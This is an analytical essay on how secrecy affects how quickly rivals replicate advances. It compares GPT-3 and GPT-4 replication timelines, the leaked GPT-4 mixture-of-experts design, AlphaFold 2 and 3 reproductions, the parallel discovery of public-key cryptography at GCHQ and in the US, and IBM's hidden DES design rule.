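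Cottier's best guess, based on mixed testimony, is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months (1–18). Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him the lab had started building larger language models soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model earlier, though she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. The timing fits Cottier's account reasonably well, since DeepMind, which had already begun, took seven months, while Google, with at least as many resources, took about 18.

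If he is right, OpenAI could have held back its strongest rivals, Google and DeepMind, only by hiding the result. Letting people use the model would have given those rivals what they lacked, even if OpenAI had withheld every technical detail. Hiding the details would have done more to slow weaker groups such as EleutherAI, but those groups were short of chips anyway.

### What holding back the result was worth

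OpenAI hid the result for a while. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allows three months for evaluation and writing, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four months. The same reasoning gives a deliberate delay of nine months for DeepMind's Gopher, whose paper came out a year after training. He thinks both companies delayed publication partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and that both delays slowed other developers significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

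On these dates, OpenAI had a working model 14 months before DeepMind did, and half of that gap came before GPT-3's release. OpenAI's delay probably did more to preserve a lead than DeepMind's, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen a model of this size succeed. By the time DeepMind finished Gopher, everyone had seen GPT-3, so DeepMind was mainly hiding what it had learned from training and the fact that it had caught up.

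Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had never published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to match GPT-3's abilities, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The figure only makes sense as a delay on top of the seven months between the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and DeepMind's Gopher, since a rival that had never heard of GPT-3 would not have finished sooner than DeepMind did. That puts the first rival model about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper.

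To get there he started from three guesses at when people in the field would have expected a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. The average trend in training compute pointed to 25 months after the actual date, the upper edge of the trend to 2 months, and a remark by one researcher to 12. He weighted them at 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He then used his judgement to cut the 11 months to six, because Turc hadn't been surprised and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018.

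The result depends heavily on the weights. Swapping the weights on the two trend estimates would turn 11 months into more than 15. The 25-month figure is an average that includes one trend line pointing to 2026, and Cottier left that line out when he calculated the uncertainty. He also says he had almost no knowledge of what DeepMind and Google were planning at the time. The estimate is decent evidence against the idea that OpenAI could have had GPT-3's abilities to itself for many years, but it is too imprecise to show whether secrecy would have added two months to the lead or a year.

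The other numbers warrant similar caution. Cottier warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, that his database is incomplete, that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his main conclusions come from argument and intuition rather than hard evidence. His intervals are personal judgements, not statistical results. He estimates that copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI one month in one place and two weeks in another. The ranking of compute first, staff second and insight third is more reliable than any single figure, because the cost differences behind it are so large.

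The date of the first successful copy is also uncertain. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's threshold. In January 2023, Cottier noted that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable overall, and he has since written that he probably would not class it as a successful replication if he were starting again. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. An openly available model as good as GPT-3 may therefore have taken longer than 23 months.

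### Groups that chose not to copy

All these dates depend on labs' willingness to replicate GPT-3 as well as their ability. Cottier knew of only two projects that set out to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's and EleutherAI's. The nine other GPT-3-like models that appeared before OPT-175B were all variations. Google made PaLM three times as large, AI21 Labs changed the vocabulary, and Naver trained its model mainly for Korean. A new model brings a company more attention and customers than a copy does, and anyone who just wanted to use GPT-3 could pay OpenAI for access. Several of GPT-3's authors founded Anthropic, which could presumably have rebuilt the model from memory but had little reason to publish a replica.

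A company that could train PaLM could have trained a model of GPT-3's size. The 23 months therefore mostly reflect how long it took before an organisation with enough chips wanted to give researchers a copy. Rivals trying to overtake OpenAI took between seven months (DeepMind) and about 18 (Google), which are better baselines for models whose developers withheld the recipe. The seven-month figure may slightly understate the time followers usually need, since DeepMind had started work before GPT-3 appeared and Cottier considers its speed unusual.

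## GPT-4: a withheld recipe, a leak and the race to match it

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, almost three years after the GPT-3 paper, and this time withheld the recipe. OpenAI's 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that the model is a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with human feedback. It gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method, citing competition and safety.

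The next day, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put competition ahead of safety as the reason for withholding the recipe. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, quotes him as saying that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly. He thought safety would become a reason later, when models could easily do great harm. If secrecy lengthened OpenAI's lead, rivals should have needed more time to match GPT-4 than they had needed to match GPT-3.

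OpenAI did publish one encouraging fact for anyone planning a run of this size. It had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, by fitting the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, and the result matched closely. A rival could conclude that a very large run is a fairly safe investment. But OpenAI attributed the accuracy to infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave the same way at every scale, and it did not describe them.

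### Seven months in hand

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on the model's risks. This date refers to the main training run, since Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Kahn that the company then spent about six months fine-tuning the model to make it safer and easier to use. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after the main run ended.

The model was already very capable in August. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of its exams before human-feedback training and 74.0% after, according to an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Free-response questions don't allow a fair comparison because the untuned model is worse at following instructions. Still, the multiple-choice results suggest that the seven months added little raw ability. OpenAI had most of GPT-4's ability while everybody else was still reacting to ChatGPT,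 which it launched in November 2022 with a weaker model.

GPT-4 was not a tightly kept secret during those months. Kahn notes that people who followed the field had been expecting a model of that name for a year or more. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually took part. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, though the two companies confirmed this only after the launch. On 24 January 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a high-level description of the design, so the pre-release period of secrecy lasted about five months for the architecture.

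OpenAI also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how a release would affect its competitors. They expected that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would slow the race. OpenAI added that a quiet launch may not help much when people can try a striking new ability for themselves. It did not explain how it had weighed the forecasters' advice against its launch date. It also listed tacit knowledge passing between scientists as a factor that could speed up rivals in other countries, and withholding a paper does not stop that.

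### The leak

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, claimed that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the PyTorch software who worked at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same, and that people shared such information but nobody wanted to say it aloud. If so, at least one person at a direct rival already knew the outline of GPT-4's design.

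On 10 July, SemiAnalysis published a fuller account for paying subscribers, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). By the next day, readers had copied the details to Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers; 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two in use at a time; about 13 trillion training tokens; and a training cost of around $63 million.

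OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters make 1.78 trillion, and Hotz's eight models of 220 billion make 1.76 trillion, although both accounts may go back to the same people. The rule of thumb for training compute, applied only to the parameters in use, gives

6 × (2 × 1.11 × 10^11) × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

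Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the figure "likely". Its estimate may rely partly on the leak, so their agreement only weakly confirms the leaked figure.

Outsiders without inside sources did less well. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written within weeks of the release, used OpenAI's published scaling curve and some older scaling laws to estimate that GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion tokens. This was a respectable guess, at roughly twice the leaked figure. But it was not possible to work out from the curve how much of the data came from each source or how OpenAI had arranged the network.

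Patel and Wong claimed that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because others could replicate it, not because it posed an existential risk. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others, including Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, to have equally capable models "in the near term". Their account of OpenAI's motive adds little to what Sutskever had already told Fortune, but their prediction is more interesting because it can be checked against release dates.

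### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, the designer replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the best few. The layer's output is

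y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where x is the token's internal representation, E_i is the i-th expert and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. The other experts do no work on that token. On the leaked figures, GPT-4 stores 1.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 222 billion of them, plus the shared parts, for each token. That is not far above GPT-3's 175 billion. The experts are blocks inside the layers and not separate models with subjects of their own, and the router learns during training which tokens to send where.

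The main attraction is a lower cost of answering users. To generate one token, a chip has to read every parameter in use from memory. For a trillion parameters stored in 16 bits each, that is 2 terabytes per token. Patel and Wong assumed that about 33 tokens a second would satisfy even fast readers, which would require reading 67 terabytes a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can together read about 27. With 222 billion parameters in use, the requirement falls to about 15.

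This also means that outsiders could infer part of the design from GPT-4's speed and price. It generated text at reading speed on chips older than the H100, and OpenAI charged only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. Anyone who believed that the model had more than a trillion parameters could infer that it did not use them all at once.

Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in the early 1990s. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for large language networks, in which a router picks a few experts for each input, and trained models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google's Switch Transformer paper of January 2021 simplified the method to one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. Competitors could thus read about a model close to GPT-4's reported size and type 19 months before GPT-4 finished training. In December 2021 Google described GLaM, a 1.2-trillion-parameter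 model that uses two experts out of 64 for each token. OpenAI lists two of the three Switch Transformer researchers, Liam Fedus and Barret Zoph, as GPT-4 contributors, though for work on reinforcement learning rather than the architecture.

### What the leak left out

Before GPT-4, Google's papers had shown that a mixture of experts could save compute, but not that one could be the best language model in the world. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 67 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, and rivals learned from the leak that a sparse design still worked at that scale. This was useful, but it could save a rival only the experiments needed to choose between a sparse network and an ordinary, dense one.

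The data remained mostly secret. The leaked account named two public collections of web text and gave a total of 13 trillion tokens, but the other sources, such as YouTube, Reddit and a large set of textbooks, were speculation. OpenAI disclosed that it had mixed in examples from two public sets of mathematics problems. Lowe told Kahn that OpenAI had also used feedback from ChatGPT's users to refine GPT-4. Rivals could not get that feedback from a leak, and it is not an algorithmic insight.

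According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 cost three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although it used only about 1.3 times as many parameters per token. The leak attributed the difference to larger clusters and lower utilisation. OpenAI reportedly had to spread the model over 128 chips, and if a router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Solving such problems takes a great deal of code and experience, which can't be conveyed in a few lines on Pastebin. The leak fits RAND's point about size, because the information that got out was short enough to post in a tweet.

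### Who matched it, and when

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is the most convenient measure. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores, intervals, release dates and compute estimates. The compute estimates are less certain for GPT-4 and Mixtral than for the Llama and Qwen models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Score (interval) | Training compute |
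|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | OpenAI | March 2023 | – | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4, second version | OpenAI | June 2023 | 3 | 121.7 (118.4–125.2) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 9 | 117.8 (114.4–120.6) | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 12 | 126.9 (124.5–131.9) | no estimate |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 13 | 122.5 (120.4–126.5) | 7.9 × 10^24 |
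| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 15 | 125.4 (122.2–128.7) | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 129.0 (126.6–132.9) | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Mixtral was the first prominent open-weight model with the leaked design. It has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Mistral released it five months after the SemiAnalysis article but could have built it from Google's papers, and no public evidence shows that the leak helped. Mixtral used about a twenty-seventh of GPT-4's compute and scored about the same as OpenAI's older and cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the architecture alone was evidently not enough to match GPT-4.

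Claude 3 Opus was the first model to pass GPT-4 on the index. Its margin was one point, well inside both intervals, so February 2024 is only a best estimate of when a rival caught up. Google followed with the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 127.1.

In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model to pass the original GPT-4. This date also depends on the measure used. In April, Llama 3 70B had already beaten the weaker June 2023 version of GPT-4, and in June, Qwen2 72B came within half a point of the original. A range of 13 to 16 months is therefore a fairer estimate of the lag than a single figure.

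Meta matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense network that does not use the design OpenAI had hidden and SemiAnalysis had revealed. Llama took about 1.8 times as much training compute, and every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. These figures suggest that OpenAI's design lowered running costs, but that a rival with enough chips could reach GPT-4's level without it.

### The comparison with GPT-3

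Rivals took 7 months to match GPT-3 with closed models and 23 months with open ones. For GPT-4, the figures appear to be 12 and 16 months. If the missing recipe had been the main obstacle, both figures should have risen, but the open-model figure fell.

The rise from 7 to 12 months is also doubtful. The 7-month figure ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher, whereas the 12-month figure ends at the public release of Claude 3 Opus. Claude's training data extends to August 2023, so Anthropic finished the main training run between 5 and 12 months after GPT-4's release, a range that includes Gopher's 7 months.

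| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | mostly published | withheld, then partly leaked |
| Gap between training and release | about 7 months (a guess) | 7 months |
| First closed rival finishes training | 7 months after release | 5–12 months after release |
| First closed rival becomes public | 12–18 months | 12 months |
| Open-weight match | 23 months or more | 13–16 months |

In like-for-like comparisons, closed rivals did not take clearly longer to match GPT-4 than GPT-3, and open rivals took less time. Secrecy could still have had an effect, because several other things changed between 2020 and 2023, and most of them should have helped rivals catch up faster.

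By the time GPT-4 was released in 2023, ChatGPT's success had convinced nearly all of the industry that scaling was worthwhile. Rivals also had far more reason to try to match GPT-4 than they had had with GPT-3. Hardly anyone had set out to copy the earlier model, but in 2023 SemiAnalysis named eight companies that it expected to match GPT-4 soon.

Compute worked in the other direction, because GPT-4 was a much bigger jump. Meta's best model in July 2023, Llama 2 70B, had used about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's compute. At the combined growth rate of 15× a year used earlier, a shortfall of that size takes

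12 × ln 26 / ln 15 ≈ 14 months

to make up. Meta needed 12, because it raised its training compute 47-fold between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. This leaves hardly any delay for secrecy to explain. The calculation is rough, and it assumes that Meta's methods improved at the average rate for the field, but it suggests that Meta was mostly waiting for chips.

Qwen2 72B provides a second check. Alibaba nearly equalled GPT-4's score with a seventh of the compute, 22 months after OpenAI had finished training. If efficiency triples each year, the field would have improved 7.5-fold in that time. So GPT-4's hidden methods look roughly as good as one would expect for August 2022, not years ahead. This check would not reveal a lead of several months, because 22 months of progress could be anything from 3-fold to 21-fold across Ho and colleagues' interval. Alibaba may also have trained on the outputs of stronger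 models, which would make its own methods look better than they were.

The outline of GPT-4's design was public before the model's release, and the details came out four months after it, so GPT-4 is an imperfect example of a secret recipe. Nobody knows how long rivals would have taken to match it if OpenAI had kept the whole design secret.

### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023, two months before its article on GPT-4, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. The memo was his own opinion, not Google's position. Outside developers had obtained the weights of Meta's first Llama model that March and were improving small models for a few hundred dollars or less. Sernau thought customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one of similar quality existed. He also doubted that Google could keep its methods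 secret, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them.

He was right that free models would match the best closed ones of his day, but he expected the challenge to come from cheap improvements to small models. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 instead came from one of the richest companies in the world and took more compute to train than GPT-4 had. For at least a year after the memo, nobody could download a model as good as the original GPT-4.

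GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and no later model has held first place for much more than three months. The top position has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures support Sernau less strongly than they seem to, because they track models rather than companies, and a lab can replace its own best model without losing its lead. More frequent releases with smaller improvements would also shorten each model's time in first place, even if rivals were no closer than before.

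Patel and Wong's view of the moat has held up better. They thought OpenAI's lasting advantages were its users, its engineers and its ability to keep moving ahead with new models. Small models eventually caught up with GPT-4. Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and took about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, scored 131.0 in December 2024, the same month OpenAI released the full version of o1, which scored 142.7.

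## AlphaFold and public-key cryptography: rediscovery without the recipe

Rivals who wanted to match GPT-4 could use the model and, after a few months, read a leaked description of it. Biologists trying to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had neither the system nor a paper for seven months, but they had seen that it worked. The mathematicians who reinvented public-key cryptography in the 1970s didn't know it was possible, because a British intelligence agency had discovered it first and kept it secret. The biologists came close within months, whereas the mathematicians took years. Knowing that something is possible may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in size and resources.

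### AlphaFold 2: a result and an outline

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests their methods on proteins whose structures are not yet public. In the fourteenth contest, in late 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second-placed team 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. CASP adds up how far each team stands above the average entrant, so the totals measure AlphaFold's margin over the field, not its accuracy. The second-placed team came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington.

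DeepMind described its system in a 30-minute talk and gave no date for releasing it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what the Washington team learned from the conference. AlphaFold 2 read the aligned sequences of related proteins directly, whereas earlier systems had used statistics calculated from them. It replaced convolution, which mostly relates neighbouring positions, with attention, which can relate distant ones. It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequences and one for a map of the distances between amino acids. A further stage adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind trained the whole system together, using errors in the final shape to adjust every layer.

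This was much more information than the fact that the problem could be solved, but much less than a recipe. The Washington team tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. They first built a two-track network that performed considerably better than their own contest entry. Then they added a third track for the protein's three-dimensional coordinates and let all three exchange information throughout. By their account, AlphaFold 2 turned to three-dimensional coordinates only after it had finished with the other two tracks. The three-track version, RoseTTAFold, performed better than the two-track version when trained on the same data. The team had used AlphaFold 2's outline to build a partly different system, not to reconstruct the original.

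RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed the second-placed entry on the contest's proteins but did not reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy. UW Medicine's press release *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* (2021) claimed that the researchers had "largely recreated the performance" of DeepMind's system. Baek and colleagues wrote only that their accuracy was approaching DeepMind's. They also entered RoseTTAFold in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, where it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins between 15 May and 19 June 2021. AlphaFold 2 did not take part. The team also used RoseTTAFold to solve four sets of X-ray data that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Models from the laboratory's previous program, trRosetta, failed on all four.

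Part of the remaining gap between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 may have come from hardware. The RoseTTAFold team's chips had too little memory for large proteins, so the team trained on fragments totalling 260 amino acids and combined the predictions. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold spent an hour and a half searching databases for related proteins, then about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of AlphaFold 2's advantage came from methods that DeepMind had not described.

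RoseTTAFold was working by 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the contest results. Its team posted a preprint in June and published the paper in *Science* on 15 July, the same day that *Nature* published DeepMind's full method in Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. DeepMind's lead was longer than five and a half months. Contestants had submitted their predictions in the summer of 2020, so AlphaFold 2 must have worked at least nine months before RoseTTAFold did. Outsiders got AlphaFold 2's full accuracy only when DeepMind published its method.

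"Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, in a remark that GeekWire (2021) repeated. His laboratory already had the second-best method in the world, so it was unusually well placed to use an outline. A group with less experience might have learned little from the same talk.

### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The new system also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind withheld the code and weights and offered a restricted web server. But the paper's supplement described the network in detail, including pseudocode, and most of the training structures came from a public database. Many scientists objected to the missing code, and DeepMind released it for academic use on 11 November.

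By then others had built their own versions. Baidu described HelixFold3 at the end of August. On 9 September, four months after the *Nature* paper, the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. The company reported that Chai-1 placed the small molecule correctly in 77% of cases on PoseBusters, a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The test has about 430 cases, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 on 17 November and reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3. They also published the training code, which DeepMind had not done.

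Withholding the code therefore protected AlphaFold 3 for about four months on this test. Rivals spent some of that time on training, which they would have needed even with the code, unless they also had the weights. They caught up in four months, whereas in 2021 the Washington team still fell short after five and a half. The fuller description probably helped, as did the money that had come into the field and the AlphaFold 2 code, which anyone could now build on.

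### How two strangers can share a secret

In conventional cryptography, the sender and recipient use the same secret key, so they must share it safely before they can communicate securely. This becomes difficult in large networks, where each pair of users might need its own key. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, puts the number of pairs at about 5,000 in a network of 100 people and about half a million in a network of 1,000.

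Public-key cryptography gives each user two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the public key to an open padlock, which anyone can close but only the owner can unlock. The mathematical version needs an operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without extra information, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

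Diffie gives a small example. The recipient picks the primes 17 and 31 and publishes their product, 527, together with the number 7. To encrypt the message 2, the sender raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 527:

2^7 mod 527 = 128.

The recipient, who knows the primes, calculates (17 − 1) × (31 − 1) = 480 and looks for a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 480. The number 343 works, because 7 × 343 = 2,401 = 5 × 480 + 1. She then computes

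128^343 mod 527 = 2

and has the message. As far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper has to find the two primes to do the same, which is easy for 527 and hopeless for a number hundreds of digits long.

A related method lets two people create a shared key over an open line. They agree publicly on a base x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both arrive at x^(ab) mod q. A listener who sees everything they send still can't feasibly work out the key.

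### GCHQ's secret

James Ellis worked on communications security at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to distribute huge quantities of keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that people could not communicate securely without a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way. He changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author proposed that the listener add noise to the telephone line and subtract it afterwards. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that a recipient who takes part in the encryption does not need to share a secret with the sender.

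Ellis then proved, in a few minutes one night, that the same was possible for written messages. His proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, relied on imaginary look-up tables far too large to build. Finding a practical version took almost four more years. Ellis was weak in number theory and left the problem to others. Several ideas failed, and he and his colleagues worried that some subtle law of mathematics prevented a solution.

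Clifford Cocks solved the problem in November 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He recounts in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that a colleague described it to him one afternoon and that he had the basis of a solution overnight. He had been studying number theory at Oxford, so he thought of factorising. He says he had not realised how many people had tried before him, some of whom thought Ellis's idea was crazy. A couple of months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, and some time after that the key exchange described above. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* puts each man's thinking time at under an hour.

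GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the discovery but did not use it, because it would have been too slow and expensive on the computers of the time. So the agency got almost nothing from its lead of several years.

GCHQ staff kept the secret well, even though it was short enough to leak easily under RAND's rule that short secrets are hard to guard. Hellman later explained the whole key exchange to Diffie in one telephone call. But few people at GCHQ knew the secret, and they did not leave for competitors who would have paid for it. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham in 1982 and asked him how he had invented the technique. Ellis revealed nothing. Diffie had evidently heard a rumour by then, but he had published his own version six years earlier. GCHQ confirmed the story in December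 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's proof.

### The same ideas in the open

Whitfield Diffie began thinking about secure telephone calls in 1965, when a friend told him that the NSA encrypted the calls within its own building. Diffie says in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, an interview with him and Martin Hellman, that the friend was wrong. Diffie arrived at the idea of public-key cryptography in May 1975, five years and four months after Ellis's proof. He writes that the discovery was recognizing that two problems could be solved, rather than solving them. The problems were sending secure messages between strangers and signing digital documents, and each had seemed impossible by definition.

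Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had reached part of the same idea in the autumn of 1974. He proposed that one person send another a million encrypted puzzles, each containing a key. The recipient solves one at random and uses its key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle to attack and has to solve half a million on average. Diffie estimated that the recipient would need about a minute and the eavesdropper about a year. Merkle's teacher could not understand the proposal, and Merkle dropped the course. He didn't learn that others were working on the problem until a draft by Diffie and Hellman reached him.

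Hellman found the key exchange in May 1976. The method matched Williamson's, except that Hellman required q to be prime. In July, according to Bomgardner, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. By Diffie's dates, they had already made it work two months earlier. GCHQ knew of the Americans' work only from their publications, so it underestimated their progress.

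Diffie and Hellman's paper reached MIT in the autumn of 1976. It described what a full public-key system would have to do but offered no way to build one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman spent several months proposing schemes and breaking them. By the spring of 1977 they had found a working system, now known as RSA, about three years and five months after Cocks found his. Cocks's method is a special case of theirs.

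The American and British groups developed nearly identical mathematics, which suggests that there were few workable solutions. Diffie noted in 1988 that all the systems then thought practical and secure were closely related, and that the search for different ones had mostly failed. Protein prediction allowed more variety, since RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a different design.

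### An attack that IBM knew about

A third cryptographic secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The government published the complete cipher but not the reasons for its design. The core of the cipher is eight small tables, called S-boxes, which scramble the data in each of 16 rounds. Before data enters a table, the cipher combines it with part of the key by XOR, which is binary addition without carrying.

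Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack such ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If a and b are the two inputs and k is the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the key cancels out and the attacker knows the difference that enters the table. Some output differences are more common than others. By following the likely ones through the rounds, with enough pairs, an attacker can work back to the key.

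Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The designers required that, for any given input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to an S-box produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction for one S-box therefore succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and the probabilities multiply with every S-box that the difference passes through. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the reasoning secret because the technique worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have weakened an American advantage. Many people suspected that IBM was hiding a weakness in DES, but the undisclosed design rule had made the cipher stronger.

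For more than a decade, outsiders could inspect the tables but did not find the attack the tables guarded against. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, reported that the extensive earlier public literature on DES contained no shortcut that saved more than half the effort of trying every key. They began work in 1988 and published their attack in about 1990. The attack still needed about 2^47 chosen messages, which made it impractical against DES.

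IBM's defence probably helped conceal the technique, because an attack that barely works against the most studied cipher is hard to notice there. Biham and Shamir developed their first version against FEAL, a Japanese cipher without the same protection. Coppersmith confirmed the history only after they published. When they asked whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew, he refused to say.

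### The value of knowing that it can be done

In the next table, each lead starts on the date insiders had the technique. Counting AlphaFold's lead from its announcement and public-key cryptography's from its invention would exaggerate the contrast between them.

| Technique | Insiders had it | What outsiders had to go on | Outsiders' version | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | by summer 2020 | the result and an outline, from late 2020 | May 2021, less accurate | at least 9 months |
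| AlphaFold 3 | by May 2024 | a detailed paper, from May 2024 | September 2024 | at least 4 months |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | nothing | autumn 1974 (Merkle), May 1975 (Diffie) | about 5 years |
| Key exchange | between 1974 and 1976 | nothing | May 1976 | at most 28 months |
| Encryption with primes | November 1973 | a statement of the problem, from 1976 | spring 1977 | about 3 years 5 months |
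| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | the finished cipher | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years |

The leads are longer where outsiders knew less, but the number of people searching also varied. In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside governments studied cryptography, and colleagues warned Diffie and Hellman against it. There were in effect two groups, Merkle in one and Diffie and Hellman in the other. If every group had the same chance of success each month, about 23 groups would have been needed to cut the 64 months between Ellis's proof and Diffie's idea to the five and a half that the Washington team needed. Far more than 23 groups entered the 2020 protein contest, so the number of groups alone could explain the gap.

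The problem with this explanation is that those groups had been working on proteins long before DeepMind's talk. The transformer, which popularised attention, dates from 2017, so they had about three years to do what Baker's laboratory did in less than six months after the talk. The same people with the same chips worked much faster once they had seen AlphaFold 2. It is impossible to tell how much of the speedup came from the result and how much from the outline, since they got both at the same conference.

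RSA separates the two better, because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had no outline of a solution, only a precise description of the goal and two respected researchers who believed it was achievable. They took about as long as the Washington team, with three people and the computers of 1976, so the era can't be the main reason for the difference between months and years. Diffie also moved faster once he realised that the problem had a solution. He thought about secure calls on and off for ten years, and a working key exchange came twelve months after that realisation.

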